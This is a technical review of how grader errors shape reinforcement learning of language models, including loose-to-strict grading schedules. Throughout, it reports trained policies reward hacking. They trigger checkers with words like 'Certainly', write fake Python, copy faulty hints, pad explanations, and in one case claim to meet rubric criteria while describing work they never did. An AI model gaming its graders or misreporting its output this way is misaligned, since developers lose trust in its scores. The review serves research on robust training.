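Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted the grades used in training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs for 374 problems from the MBPP dataset, and rewarded each program for the share of three tests it passed. Occasionally, they swapped all the passes and fails for a whole group of 16 programs. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the tests intact.

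| Groups reversed | J | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

At 20% noise, the average signal was two fifths weaker, but the model ended within a percentage point of the result without noise. A weaker signal mainly slows learning, and these runs were long enough to make up most of the delay. The scores are averages of three to six runs, and the true effect of 20% noise could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

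Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It reverses every comparison in that group but leaves the other groups in the correct order. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though they had only two runs with individual reversals.

Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that level and the formula predicts only slower learning.

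One problem is that the formula assumes errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of reward noise make the same assumption. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though some of that may only reflect how hard the prompt was.

### Are random false passes worse than random false rejections?

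Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they caution that the results can't show which error is worse. In those runs, one random draw determined whether every passing test in a group became a fail, and another determined whether every failing test became a pass. If only one change occurred, all the programs got the same grade and the policy learned nothing from the group. If both occurred, the grades were reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chance of each outcome unchanged, so the errors are interchangeable in this design.

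Other experiments separate the two kinds of error, and most find that false passes do more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and added one kind of error at a time. The average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean grades, 47.8 with 10% false rejections and 46.8 with 10% false passes. J is 0.9 in both noisy cases, so the formula predicts no difference. Each score is the average of three runs, and a gap of one point could easily change on a repeat. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, J was only 0.3. The policy reached 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

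*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an opposite result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found that random false rejections did more damage than false passes on GSM8K. The policy's accuracy may explain some of the disagreement. False passes should do more harm when the policy is usually wrong, as the code-writing policy was, whereas many models are mostly right on GSM8K. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied accuracy while holding the grader's errors fixed.

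### Errors that follow a pattern

Two graders can start with the same J and the same 18% false-pass rate but differ in how far the policy can exploit them. If a grader passes wrong answers at random, no way of writing a wrong answer makes it more likely to pass. If it passes the wrong answers that end with a confident summary, the policy can add such a summary to every answer, and the false-pass rate can climb towards 100%.

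Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared false passes with false rejections in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added chosen errors to an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random noise of either kind delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

Systematic false rejections also only delayed learning in the main experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical layout, the models stopped using that layout and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi describe another checker that rejected correct answers written in English, which a model got around by answering in Chinese.

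False passes with a pattern did more damage, and how much depended on the pattern:

- **Near misses.** The checker passed wrong answers that were close to the true value. By about step 50 it was passing almost everything, and accuracy stopped rising.
- **The word "Certainly".** The checker passed any answer containing it. The model learned to open with the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.
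- **The word "python".** The model began writing imitation Python code with an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

An answer can contain "Certainly" and still be right, so the only harm from writing it is that the policy loses its incentive to improve. In these runs, however, writing "python" came with a habit that made the answer wrong. Training reinforced that habit and discouraged the ordinary working that had produced right answers.

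The total error rate predicted the damage poorly. Training could collapse even when the checker made very few false passes at the start. In one comparison, a checker that passed wrong answers unevenly around the true value caused a collapse, while one that passed them evenly made more errors but caused only a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made a trigger word work only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because it no longer raised the expected reward enough.

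### Rising acceptance and falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) contains the clearest example of the formula failing. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer by replacing each digit with a pair of digits from a table. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error in the other digits, so copying the hint always earned a pass.

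After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

At the start, the checker passed about 56% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, so its J was 0.44. If the errors had been random, the policy should have improved at a bit under half speed. But they weren't random, because the policy could get any wrong answer passed by copying.

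Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues deliberately made the exploit easy to learn by fine-tuning the model on examples, 30% of which copied the hint. The experiment shows what happens once a policy has a reliable exploit, but it doesn't measure how often policies find one unaided.

Their analysis explains how both trends can come from the same updates. If p is the share of answers that pass and q is the share of those passes that are undeserved, then

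correct answers = p × (1 − q)

Correctness falls whenever growth in q lowers it by more than growth in p raises it. Two effects can raise q. First, undeserved passes contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may further raise the probability of exploits, which could happen if exploits and right answers share a layout. This second effect can instead lower q if learning to do the task moves the policy away from exploits.

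In a simplified simulation, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. When 10% of passes were undeserved at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but they make the earlier arithmetic more worrying. For a policy that is right 5% of the time, 77% of the loose grader's passes are undeserved, compared with 35% of the strict grader's.

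Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't detect this kind of failure from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers, grades and updates would be identical if every accepted answer were right. Detecting it requires some information about correctness from outside the grader.

### Graders that score too high or too low

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request with ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program identified which features decided the outcome. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and no others.

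They then trained the model for 150 steps with the exact grader and with several faulty ones. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Scores compared with the truth | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equal | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards reasons that suffice, ignores irrelevant ones | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
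| Rewards finding the real reasons, ignores irrelevant ones | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | Too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses an LLM to identify the cited features | Mixed | 0.865 |

The graders that ignored irrelevant reasons led the model to pad its explanations. One answer from late in training cited eight features when only three decided the case. The grader that checked only the decision gave the model almost nothing to learn from, because nearly all the answers had the right decision and so received the same grade.

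Scores that were too low did no harm if the order was right. The grader with a missing rule scored explanations far below their true value, but it usually ranked the better of two explanations higher. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any penalty that falls on all the answers equally. The LLM grader also ranked explanations well, and in a single run, the model trained with it did as well as those trained with the exact grader.

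Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations, and multiplied this by the share of training steps that produced an update. When this product was equal, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A replication with other software and models gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. This is fair evidence that scoring too high is worse, but the size of the difference is unknown. The damage was also much smaller in the replication, where the first of the padding graders lowered true reward by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally.

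Their advice is to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose". The table supports this less firmly than the ratio does. The noisy grader scored too low, and the models trained with it ended about as badly as the ones that learned to pad. It also misread features at random, so it was nothing like a grader designed to be strict. No grader in the experiment rejected doubtful work to keep bad work out, so applying the advice to strict graders is an extrapolation.

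### False passes that a policy did not exploit

A grader can also give consistent false passes for a long time without the policy learning to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two ways. One version earned reward by passing the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, while the other had to pass about a hundred additional tests per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

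The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new problems, scored with the additional tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind. The upper bound on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand. The extra reward was therefore mostly false, but it did little damage to what the model learned.

These false passes were systematic, because a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups. Still, false passes did not grow as a share of the rewarded answers. Their share also did not grow in further 800-step runs with two other models, though for one of them a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

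The errors seem to have shared nothing that the model could reuse. Zhang found 55 wrong programs on the problem that leaked the most reward, and no two were the same. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A wrong program that passes three particular tests doesn't help on the next problem, whereas copying the hint in Moya and colleagues' experiment worked on every problem. The same explanation fits Yue and Vance's memorised wrong answers, which the grader rarely accepted on new questions.

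Two details weaken the contrast. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and found that only 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the tests. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that works across problems.

### A more accurate checker can be a worse reward

The most accurate checker isn't always the best one to train with, as Huang and colleagues found with their improved grader. A small, informal experiment on GSM8K gives a weaker example. It compared three ways of extracting the final answer from solutions by Qwen2.5-0.5B. The lenient method accepted the right number anywhere in the text, another took the last number, and the strict one accepted only a number inside the requested tags.

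On 500 solutions, the last-number reader was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines both kinds of error). The lenient reader scored 0.81 and the strict one 0.47. But when each reader was used to reward a model in training, the model rewarded by the last-number reader solved only 32% of test problems. The models rewarded by the other two readers solved 46% and 48%, and the untrained model solved 46%.

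The gap is only seven or eight answers on 50 test problems, with one run per reader, so it may be chance. When the model chose its words with some randomness, as it does in training, the last-number reader came second on a different measure. The strict reader's run is more informative. The share of answers the reader accepted as correct rose from 10% to 27%, while the use of the tags rose from 42% to 89%. Much of that apparent progress came from the model learning to use the right format and so avoid false rejections.

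### What decides which error costs more

The effect of a grading error on training depends mainly on whether the policy can change its answers to exploit the error. If the policy can trigger a false pass on any prompt, training makes the answers that trigger it more common. Training also moves the policy away from whatever the grader rejects, but the policy loses little by avoiding a false rejection when a good answer can take another form, such as a different layout.

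False rejections harm training when the grader accepts no other form of the right answer. Gupta and Joshi note that false rejections covering a whole subject area caused a plateau in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. They also cite a grader that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. An overall false-rejection rate would not show this difference, and right answers are scarcest on the hardest problems. In another study they cite, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

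When neither false passes nor false rejections follow a pattern the policy can learn, their relative harm depends more on the policy's accuracy. False passes tend to do more harm while the policy is usually wrong, and false rejections tend to do more once it is usually right.

J also gives a rough limit on exploitation for the two made-up graders. The loose grader loses its advantage over the strict one once exploitation raises its false-pass rate from 18% to 32%, if the strict grader's rates stay the same. The false-pass rates of Haosen Wang's three graders of similar size rose by more than that, by 31 to 62 points. If those graders still rejected a fifth of right answers by the end, their J had fallen from between 0.5 and 0.65 to 0.33, 0.04 and −0.09.

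A strict grader's false passes can multiply in the same way if they follow a pattern, so a rate that starts low may not stay low. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

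## Why begin with a loose grader?

The argument for starting with a loose grader is that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and that rewarding these moves the policy towards right answers. A strict grader fails nearly everything that a weak policy writes, so most groups of answers get identical grades and give GRPO no training signal. A loose grader passes some of those answers, so more groups get mixed grades. That would not be reason enough to use a loose grader if all wrong answers were equally far from right. In the made-up example, when the policy was right 5% of the time, the strict grader gave a stronger signal than the loose one.

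### The procedure

For a policy that writes proofs, the scheme would work like this:

1. The developer writes two sets of grading instructions. The loose set lets the grader pass a proof with small gaps, or give it part marks. The strict set tells the grader to fail a proof with any fault.
2. The policy trains with GRPO, and the grader judges each proof once under the loose instructions.
3. The developer regularly checks whether to switch. The trigger can be a number of steps, a target score, or the point at which the score stops rising.
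4. After the switch, the grader judges each proof several times under the strict instructions, without seeing its earlier verdicts. With five gradings, a proof earns a reward of 1 if at least three of them pass it, and 0 otherwise.

### How often a group has mixed grades

Suppose each answer in a group of G passes with probability p. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. So the chance of a group with both passes and fails is

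1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Share of answers that pass | Mixed groups, 8 answers each | Mixed groups, 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% |

With groups of eight, 15% of groups are mixed under a strict grader that passes 2% of answers, and 83% are mixed under a loose grader that passes 20%. To reach 83% with the strict grader, the policy would have to write about 88 answers to each prompt, eleven times as many. The loose stage has to end because, once the policy passes almost every time, the loose grader is as uninformative as the strict one was at the start (last row).

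The formula assumes that answers are independent and that every prompt is equally hard. If a policy always passes on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, its overall pass rate is 20% but no group has mixed grades. A group with identical grades can still change the policy a little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* points out that many versions of GRPO penalize drift from a reference model, whatever the grades are.

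Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, trained Qwen3-8B to write code, with eight programs per problem, and counted the uninformative groups, meaning those with practically identical rewards. When a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, 66% of groups were uninformative, and the average score on six coding benchmarks was 47.9. When the reward was the share of tests passed, 43% were uninformative, and the score was 48.4. A third reward, from a trained scoring model, left only 14% uninformative and led to a score of 48.5. So reducing the share of uninformative groups did little by itself to raise benchmark scores.

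### Most of the extra passes are undeserved

Suppose 2% of the policy's answers are correct and the strict grader passes exactly those. The loose grader passes them too, along with wrong answers that make up another 18% of the total, so 90% of the answers it rewards are wrong.

Only 15% of groups of eight answers contain a right answer. Another 68% have mixed grades but no right answer, so the loose grader's extra signal comes entirely from comparing wrong answers with each other. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that GRPO adds to the danger by giving extra weight to rare passes, which strongly reinforces an answer that passed by luck.

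In a second set of runs by Moya and colleagues, 61% of accepted answers were undeserved at the start, and training reduced the share of correct answers from 31.2% to 0.5%. However, those undeserved passes came from copying a faulty hint, which doesn't help a model learn the task. By contrast, a proof that omits one case may contain most of a complete proof. The loose stage can therefore work even if most passes are undeserved, as long as making the flawed answers more likely also makes correct answers more likely.

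### Partial credit in programming

Programming is a good place to study this because a developer can first reward a program for the share of tests it passes and later require it to pass them all. The tests replace the LLM grader, so these experiments measure the effect of the order of rewards, but not the effect of persuasive answers on a grader.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success. It used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game, rewritten in an invented programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, and training it with the strict reward made no progress. With the reward for partial success, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still solving less than 0.01% of puzzles completely.

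Sun and colleagues then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The loose stage had made complete solutions just common enough for the strict reward to reinforce them. With 768 answers per step, a success rate of 0.5% would give about four complete solutions each time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no such benefit on ordinary programming problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 768 steps with each reward:

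| Reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All tests required throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests for 256 steps, then all required | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. It also did not improve the final result with two other models or with a different training algorithm.

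To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs had passed every test. They made one small update using partial credit, then measured whether a known correct program had become more likely. On average, its probability barely changed, because training on some of the 16 programs raised it and training on others lowered it.

In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program closer to a correct solution passed fewer because of a logical error. Partial credit rewarded the first and penalised the second. An LLM that compared the programs with a correct solution found that, on 57% of the problems, a program with the wrong approach scored above its group's average while one that needed only minor repairs scored below it.

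The two experiments probably had different results because the models started with different abilities. Sun and colleagues' model never earned the strict reward, so even an imprecise reward was better than none. Li and colleagues' model could already solve many problems, so it could learn from the strict reward. The puzzles also all belonged to one family, so progress on one was likely to help with the others. A loose stage is therefore likely to help more when the strict grader passes almost nothing.

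Better partial credit may also help. *Beyond Binary* (2026) shows that when many tests are easy, rewarding the share of tests passed favors passing easy tests over making progress on hard ones, and it proposes a reward that corrects for this. *CodeLift* (2026) reports that training on software-engineering tasks collapsed early when the reward was the share of tests passed. It instead groups tests that the same programs pass, so that a large cluster of similar tests can't dominate the reward. As the policy improves, tests that every program passes fall into a single group and lose most of their influence, so the reward becomes stricter without a scheduled switch.

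For proofs, a grader could give credit only for the part before the first error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) did this with a proof checker that tests each step. Combining rewards for steps with rewards for the whole proof worked better than using either alone, and performance fell when steps after the first error could still earn credit. An LLM grader would have to locate the first error itself, which is harder than deciding whether a proof has one.

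### Adding criteria over time

Two projects with LLM graders come closer to the proposed scheme. Both start with part of a rubric and later add or emphasise other criteria, but neither makes the grader stricter on any single criterion.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write stories and answer health questions. They added one criterion to the rubric every 100 steps for stories and every 50 for health. The newest criterion always carried half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half. An unchanged copy of the starting model compared the answers in pairs, and an answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. They also tested using ordinary scores instead of pairwise comparisons, and using the whole rubric from the start.

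| Grading | Criteria | Stories: win rate against the untrained model | HealthBench: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | All from the start | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Scores | Added over time | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Pairs | All from the start | 69.6% | not reported |
| Pairs | Added over time | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Adding criteria gradually helped a lot on health questions. For stories, it helped slightly with pairs and not at all with scores, and switching from scores to pairs mattered much more. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects, are easier to score reliably than plot quality.

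The order of the criteria may not matter much. With three random orders, the win rates for stories were 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, no worse than with the chosen order. On a second writing benchmark, the random orders gave win rates from 51.4% to 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the chosen order. The benefit may therefore come from changing the target from time to time, which gives a policy less time to exploit any one criterion. That would be a reason to change graders during training, but not necessarily to start with the loose one.

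In *RuCL*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ordered their criteria by difficulty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images, with 70% of the reward for a correct final answer and 30% for meeting a rubric. Four criteria, such as identifying the relevant part of the image, were easy for the untrained model. Two others, reasoning without gaps and backing each inference with something visible, were hard. The hard criteria had no weight at first and gained weight later.

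They use this order because a criterion the policy rarely meets gives a noisy signal. If the policy meets a criterion with probability p, the standard deviation of the grade divided by its mean is √(1/p − 1). This ratio is 7 for a criterion met 2% of the time, 2 at 20% and 0.33 at 90%. But the ratio overstates the value of easy criteria, because GRPO learns only from differences in grade between answers to the same prompt, and a criterion that every answer meets creates none.

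| Reward | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 57.1 |
| All six criteria weighted equally | 57.6 |
| Hard criteria phased in at a steady rate | 58.4 |
| Hard criteria phased in along an S-shaped curve | 60.1 |

About half of the S-shaped schedule's lead over the steady one comes from a single object-counting test. The result for equal weights may also be too low. Chen and colleagues give its average on general benchmarks as 59.3, but the three scores they list average 60.9, which would put equal weights level with the steady schedule on those tests. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for phasing in hard criteria.

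### When to switch

A partial standard seems to be useful only for a while. Motwani and colleagues trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. The models kept improving on their criterion, but their stories' overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Sun and colleagues' reward for partial success also stopped helping after about 100 steps. That number may not carry over to other tasks, so a rule based on the policy's progress is safer than a fixed number of steps.

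Chen and colleagues began to phase in the hard criteria once the average score on the easy ones had been at least 0.9 for 20 steps in a row, and the final result was 60.1. Requiring only 10 such steps lowered it to 57.8, barely better than with equal weights, while requiring 30 lowered it only to 59.7. Switching too early therefore hurt the result more than switching a little late.

Wang, Li and Cheng trained a model with rewards that emphasised valid syntax first, then programs that run, then passing tests. After at least 12 checks in a stage, they fitted a straight line to the last eight results. If two checks in a row showed no clear upward trend, they restored the best version of the model from that stage and moved to the next. Averaged over three runs each, the final score was 50.3 with this rule, 49.6 with switches at fixed times and 49.1 with all the rewards combined from the start,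 with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Even the last stage gave credit for passing some of the tests, so the comparison supports staging the rewards more than it supports ending with a strict grader.

Both rules would be risky with a loose LLM grader if they relied on the grader's own scores. A policy that learned to fool the grader would soon score 0.9, or would appear to improve as long as false passes kept increasing. Wang, Li and Cheng avoided this by running programs on problems kept out of training. For proofs or essays, a reference panel could supply the score for the switching rule.

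### Can a loose start do lasting harm?

An older experiment found that rewarding partial success can greatly slow learning. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires a long sequence of correct moves. The agents earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and some also earned rewards for following written instructions. In the table, learning speed is measured by the area under the learning curve.

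| Reward for following instructions | Learning speed | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Complete matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches at a reduced reward | 0.183 | 73% |
| Partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 17% |

When the agent was rewarded for completing the instructions in any order, it kept trying to follow the last one, walking to the door, without first getting the key. A proof grader could cause the same problem by giving credit for a correct conclusion before the policy has learned to prove it.

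Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn also show that the push towards success depends on how much more reward a complete success gets than a partial one, and disappears if both get the same. This is an argument for giving flawed proofs part marks rather than passing them, because a pass gives them the same reward as sound proofs.

The result does not transfer directly to language models. The agents in the table could find solutions without any instructions because they had a bonus for exploring. Agents without the bonus failed every time, and adding rewards for complete matches raised their success rate to 100%. A policy that never solves its problems is more like these agents. The partial rewards also stayed in place throughout training, whereas the proposed scheme withdraws them.

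The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that every reward added to guide learning gives the policy something else to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to earn reward.

A later strict stage can undo some of the damage. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean and that learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. The team repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. Cheating fell, and at step 96 the model produced a higher share of valid proofs than the cheating version had at step 100. However, the repaired reward used a program that could recognise the cheats exactly. If a loose grader and a strict one are the same LLM with different instructions, both may miss the same cheat, and switching to the strict one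 would not stop the model from using it.

A habit can also last because the policy no longer produces anything else. Every answer in a group then has the same flaw, the strict grader fails them all, and the policy gets no signal to change. Motwani and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the model's word choices remained during training. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with a fixed rubric, but only to 93% when they compared answers in pairs and added criteria over time. A developer could check entropy before switching to the strict grader, since a policy with little variety left may not respond to it.

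### Other ways to get a signal

It makes sense to find out why no answers pass before loosening a grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using LLMs to examine a coding model's groups of answers when none had passed, and to check for unclear requirements, broken software environments, grading failures and real difficulty. If the strict grader is rejecting correct answers, it is better to fix it than to use a looser one that passes wrong answers.

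Another option is to train on easier problems. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, at least half the groups are mixed when the pass rate is between about 8% and 92%, so a problem can be fairly hard and still be useful. Some training programs discard groups with identical grades after grading. *Where Groups Split* (2026) instead tries to predict which prompts will give mixed groups. Removing a problem after one failed group would be hasty, because a problem with a 5% pass rate gives eight identical grades about two thirds of the time. Choosing problems avoids the extra false passes of a loose grader, but it requires some problems that the policy can already solve occasionally, and Sun and colleagues' model had none in its puzzle family.

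*VeriGate* (2026) uses a more lenient reward only when a check of the final answers gives no signal. If the check gives the answers in a group mixed grades, those grades are the reward. If the grades are all the same, a second model scores the individual steps. In a comparison run that used only step scores as the reward, the scores rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. VeriGate showed much less of this hacking. Because it chooses the reward separately for each group, it also doesn't need a preset time to switch graders, and the step scores matter less as the policy solves more problems.

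### Warm starts

A developer can also strengthen the policy before reinforcement learning, so that some of its answers pass a strict grader. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answer and learns, at each word, to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Both were followed by reinforcement learning with a rubric grader.

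For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an independent grader that required evidence for each criterion gave these scores:

| Preparation | HealthBench | Research questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Preparing the model with either fine-tuning or distillation helped, and distillation helped more. Longer fine-tuning often left less room for later improvement, while longer distillation did not. Distillation also kept the model's word choices more varied, though Wang, Shi and colleagues caution that this does not prove why it worked better.

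The larger difference was in reward hacking. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a phrase search found that 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers mentioned the rubric or asserted their own correctness, structure or length, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's answers. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the fine-tuned model described the derivation it was supposed to give, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the distilled model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

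Wang, Shi and colleagues then told the same grader not to credit such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers. The fine-tuned model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled model's from 0.894 to 0.889.

They suspect that the habit began with the teacher, which had instructions to write answers that maximised the rubric score. If some of those answers claimed to meet the criteria, the policy would have learned to do the same, and the grader would have rewarded it. This would show the danger of an early habit, although the habit would have come from imitation rather than a loose grader. In another run without the teacher's instruction, the fine-tuned model still learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

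Distillation looks like the safer preparation in this study, but it requires a teacher model that is better at the task than the student. The developer of a leading model may not have such a teacher, and would then have to rely on easier problems or partial credit.

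## Why make the grader strict later, and what does strictness cost?

If a grader's error rates stay fixed, false passes do less damage as training goes on, because a better policy writes fewer wrong answers and a smaller share of the rewarded answers are wrong. A strict late stage would make sense if the damage grew instead. The table gives the share of passing answers that are wrong for the two made-up graders, and for the loose grader after a policy has learned to get 90% of its wrong answers accepted.

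| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Loose grader (18% false passes) | Strict grader (2% false passes, 30% false rejections) | Loose grader once exploited (90% false passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 35% | 94% |
| 20% | 42% | 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 15% | 3% | 47% |
| 80% | 4% | 1% | 18% |
| 95% | 1% | under 1% | 5% |

The earlier calculation of signal strength supports the same conclusion. Once 95% of answers are right, the loose grader's signal is about three times as strong as the strict grader's. If error rates never changed, a developer would do better to start strict and finish loose. Starting loose and finishing strict could still be justified if the loose grader's false-pass rate rises during training, or if the loose grader stops distinguishing between answers.

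### The false-pass rate climbs

Haosen Wang's runs show how quickly this can happen. One 3-billion-parameter grader passed 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start, about half by step 17, and 86% after step 100. In each of the twelve pairings, the false-pass rate closed 30% of the gap between its starting value and 100% in an average of 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing. The policies were very small and had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the step counts may not carry over to larger runs.

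A rising false-pass rate can cancel the benefit of a better policy. In the table, when a policy goes from 20% to 50% right but its false-pass rate goes from 18% to 90%, the share of its passes that are undeserved rises slightly, from 42% to 47%.

A stricter grader helps with this only if it rejects what the policy has learned to write. It has a good chance of doing so when the exploit is incomplete work. The undeserved credits that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all came from applying criteria loosely, such as accepting one part of a two-part requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested a prompt aimed at such mistakes, which told the grader to give credit only when a response explicitly and completely satisfied a criterion. The prompt made GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B considerably better graders. But a strictly worded prompt may not help a grader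 catch an ordinary arithmetic mistake, like the wrong total of 31 pictures, if the grader doesn't redo the sum.

One argument for using a strict grader from the beginning is that a policy trained with a loose one may already be exploiting a pattern when the strict stage starts. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, a policy began to exploit a pattern after collecting between 234 and 804 rewards for it. A loose grader accepts the pattern more often, so the policy collects those rewards sooner.

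### A loose grader stops telling answers apart

When half of all answers pass, 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, but only 34% do when 95% pass. In three of Haosen Wang's pairings, the grader accepted at least 99% of the policy's answers to test problems by step 150. At that rate, with pass-or-fail grades, no more than 8% of groups would be mixed.

Motwani and colleagues saw something similar with numerical scores. When they used the whole story-writing rubric from the start, the training score climbed almost to its maximum, while the win rate against the untrained model levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. When they used pairwise comparisons and added criteria over time, the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. Pairwise comparison avoids saturation without a change in strictness because, if every comparison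 has a winner, the average reward stays at one half however good the policy becomes.

A policy also can't learn a distinction that its grader doesn't make. Yue and Vance gave their policies a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default setting, the Qwen3.5-9B grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. The Llama policy gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with the answer key.

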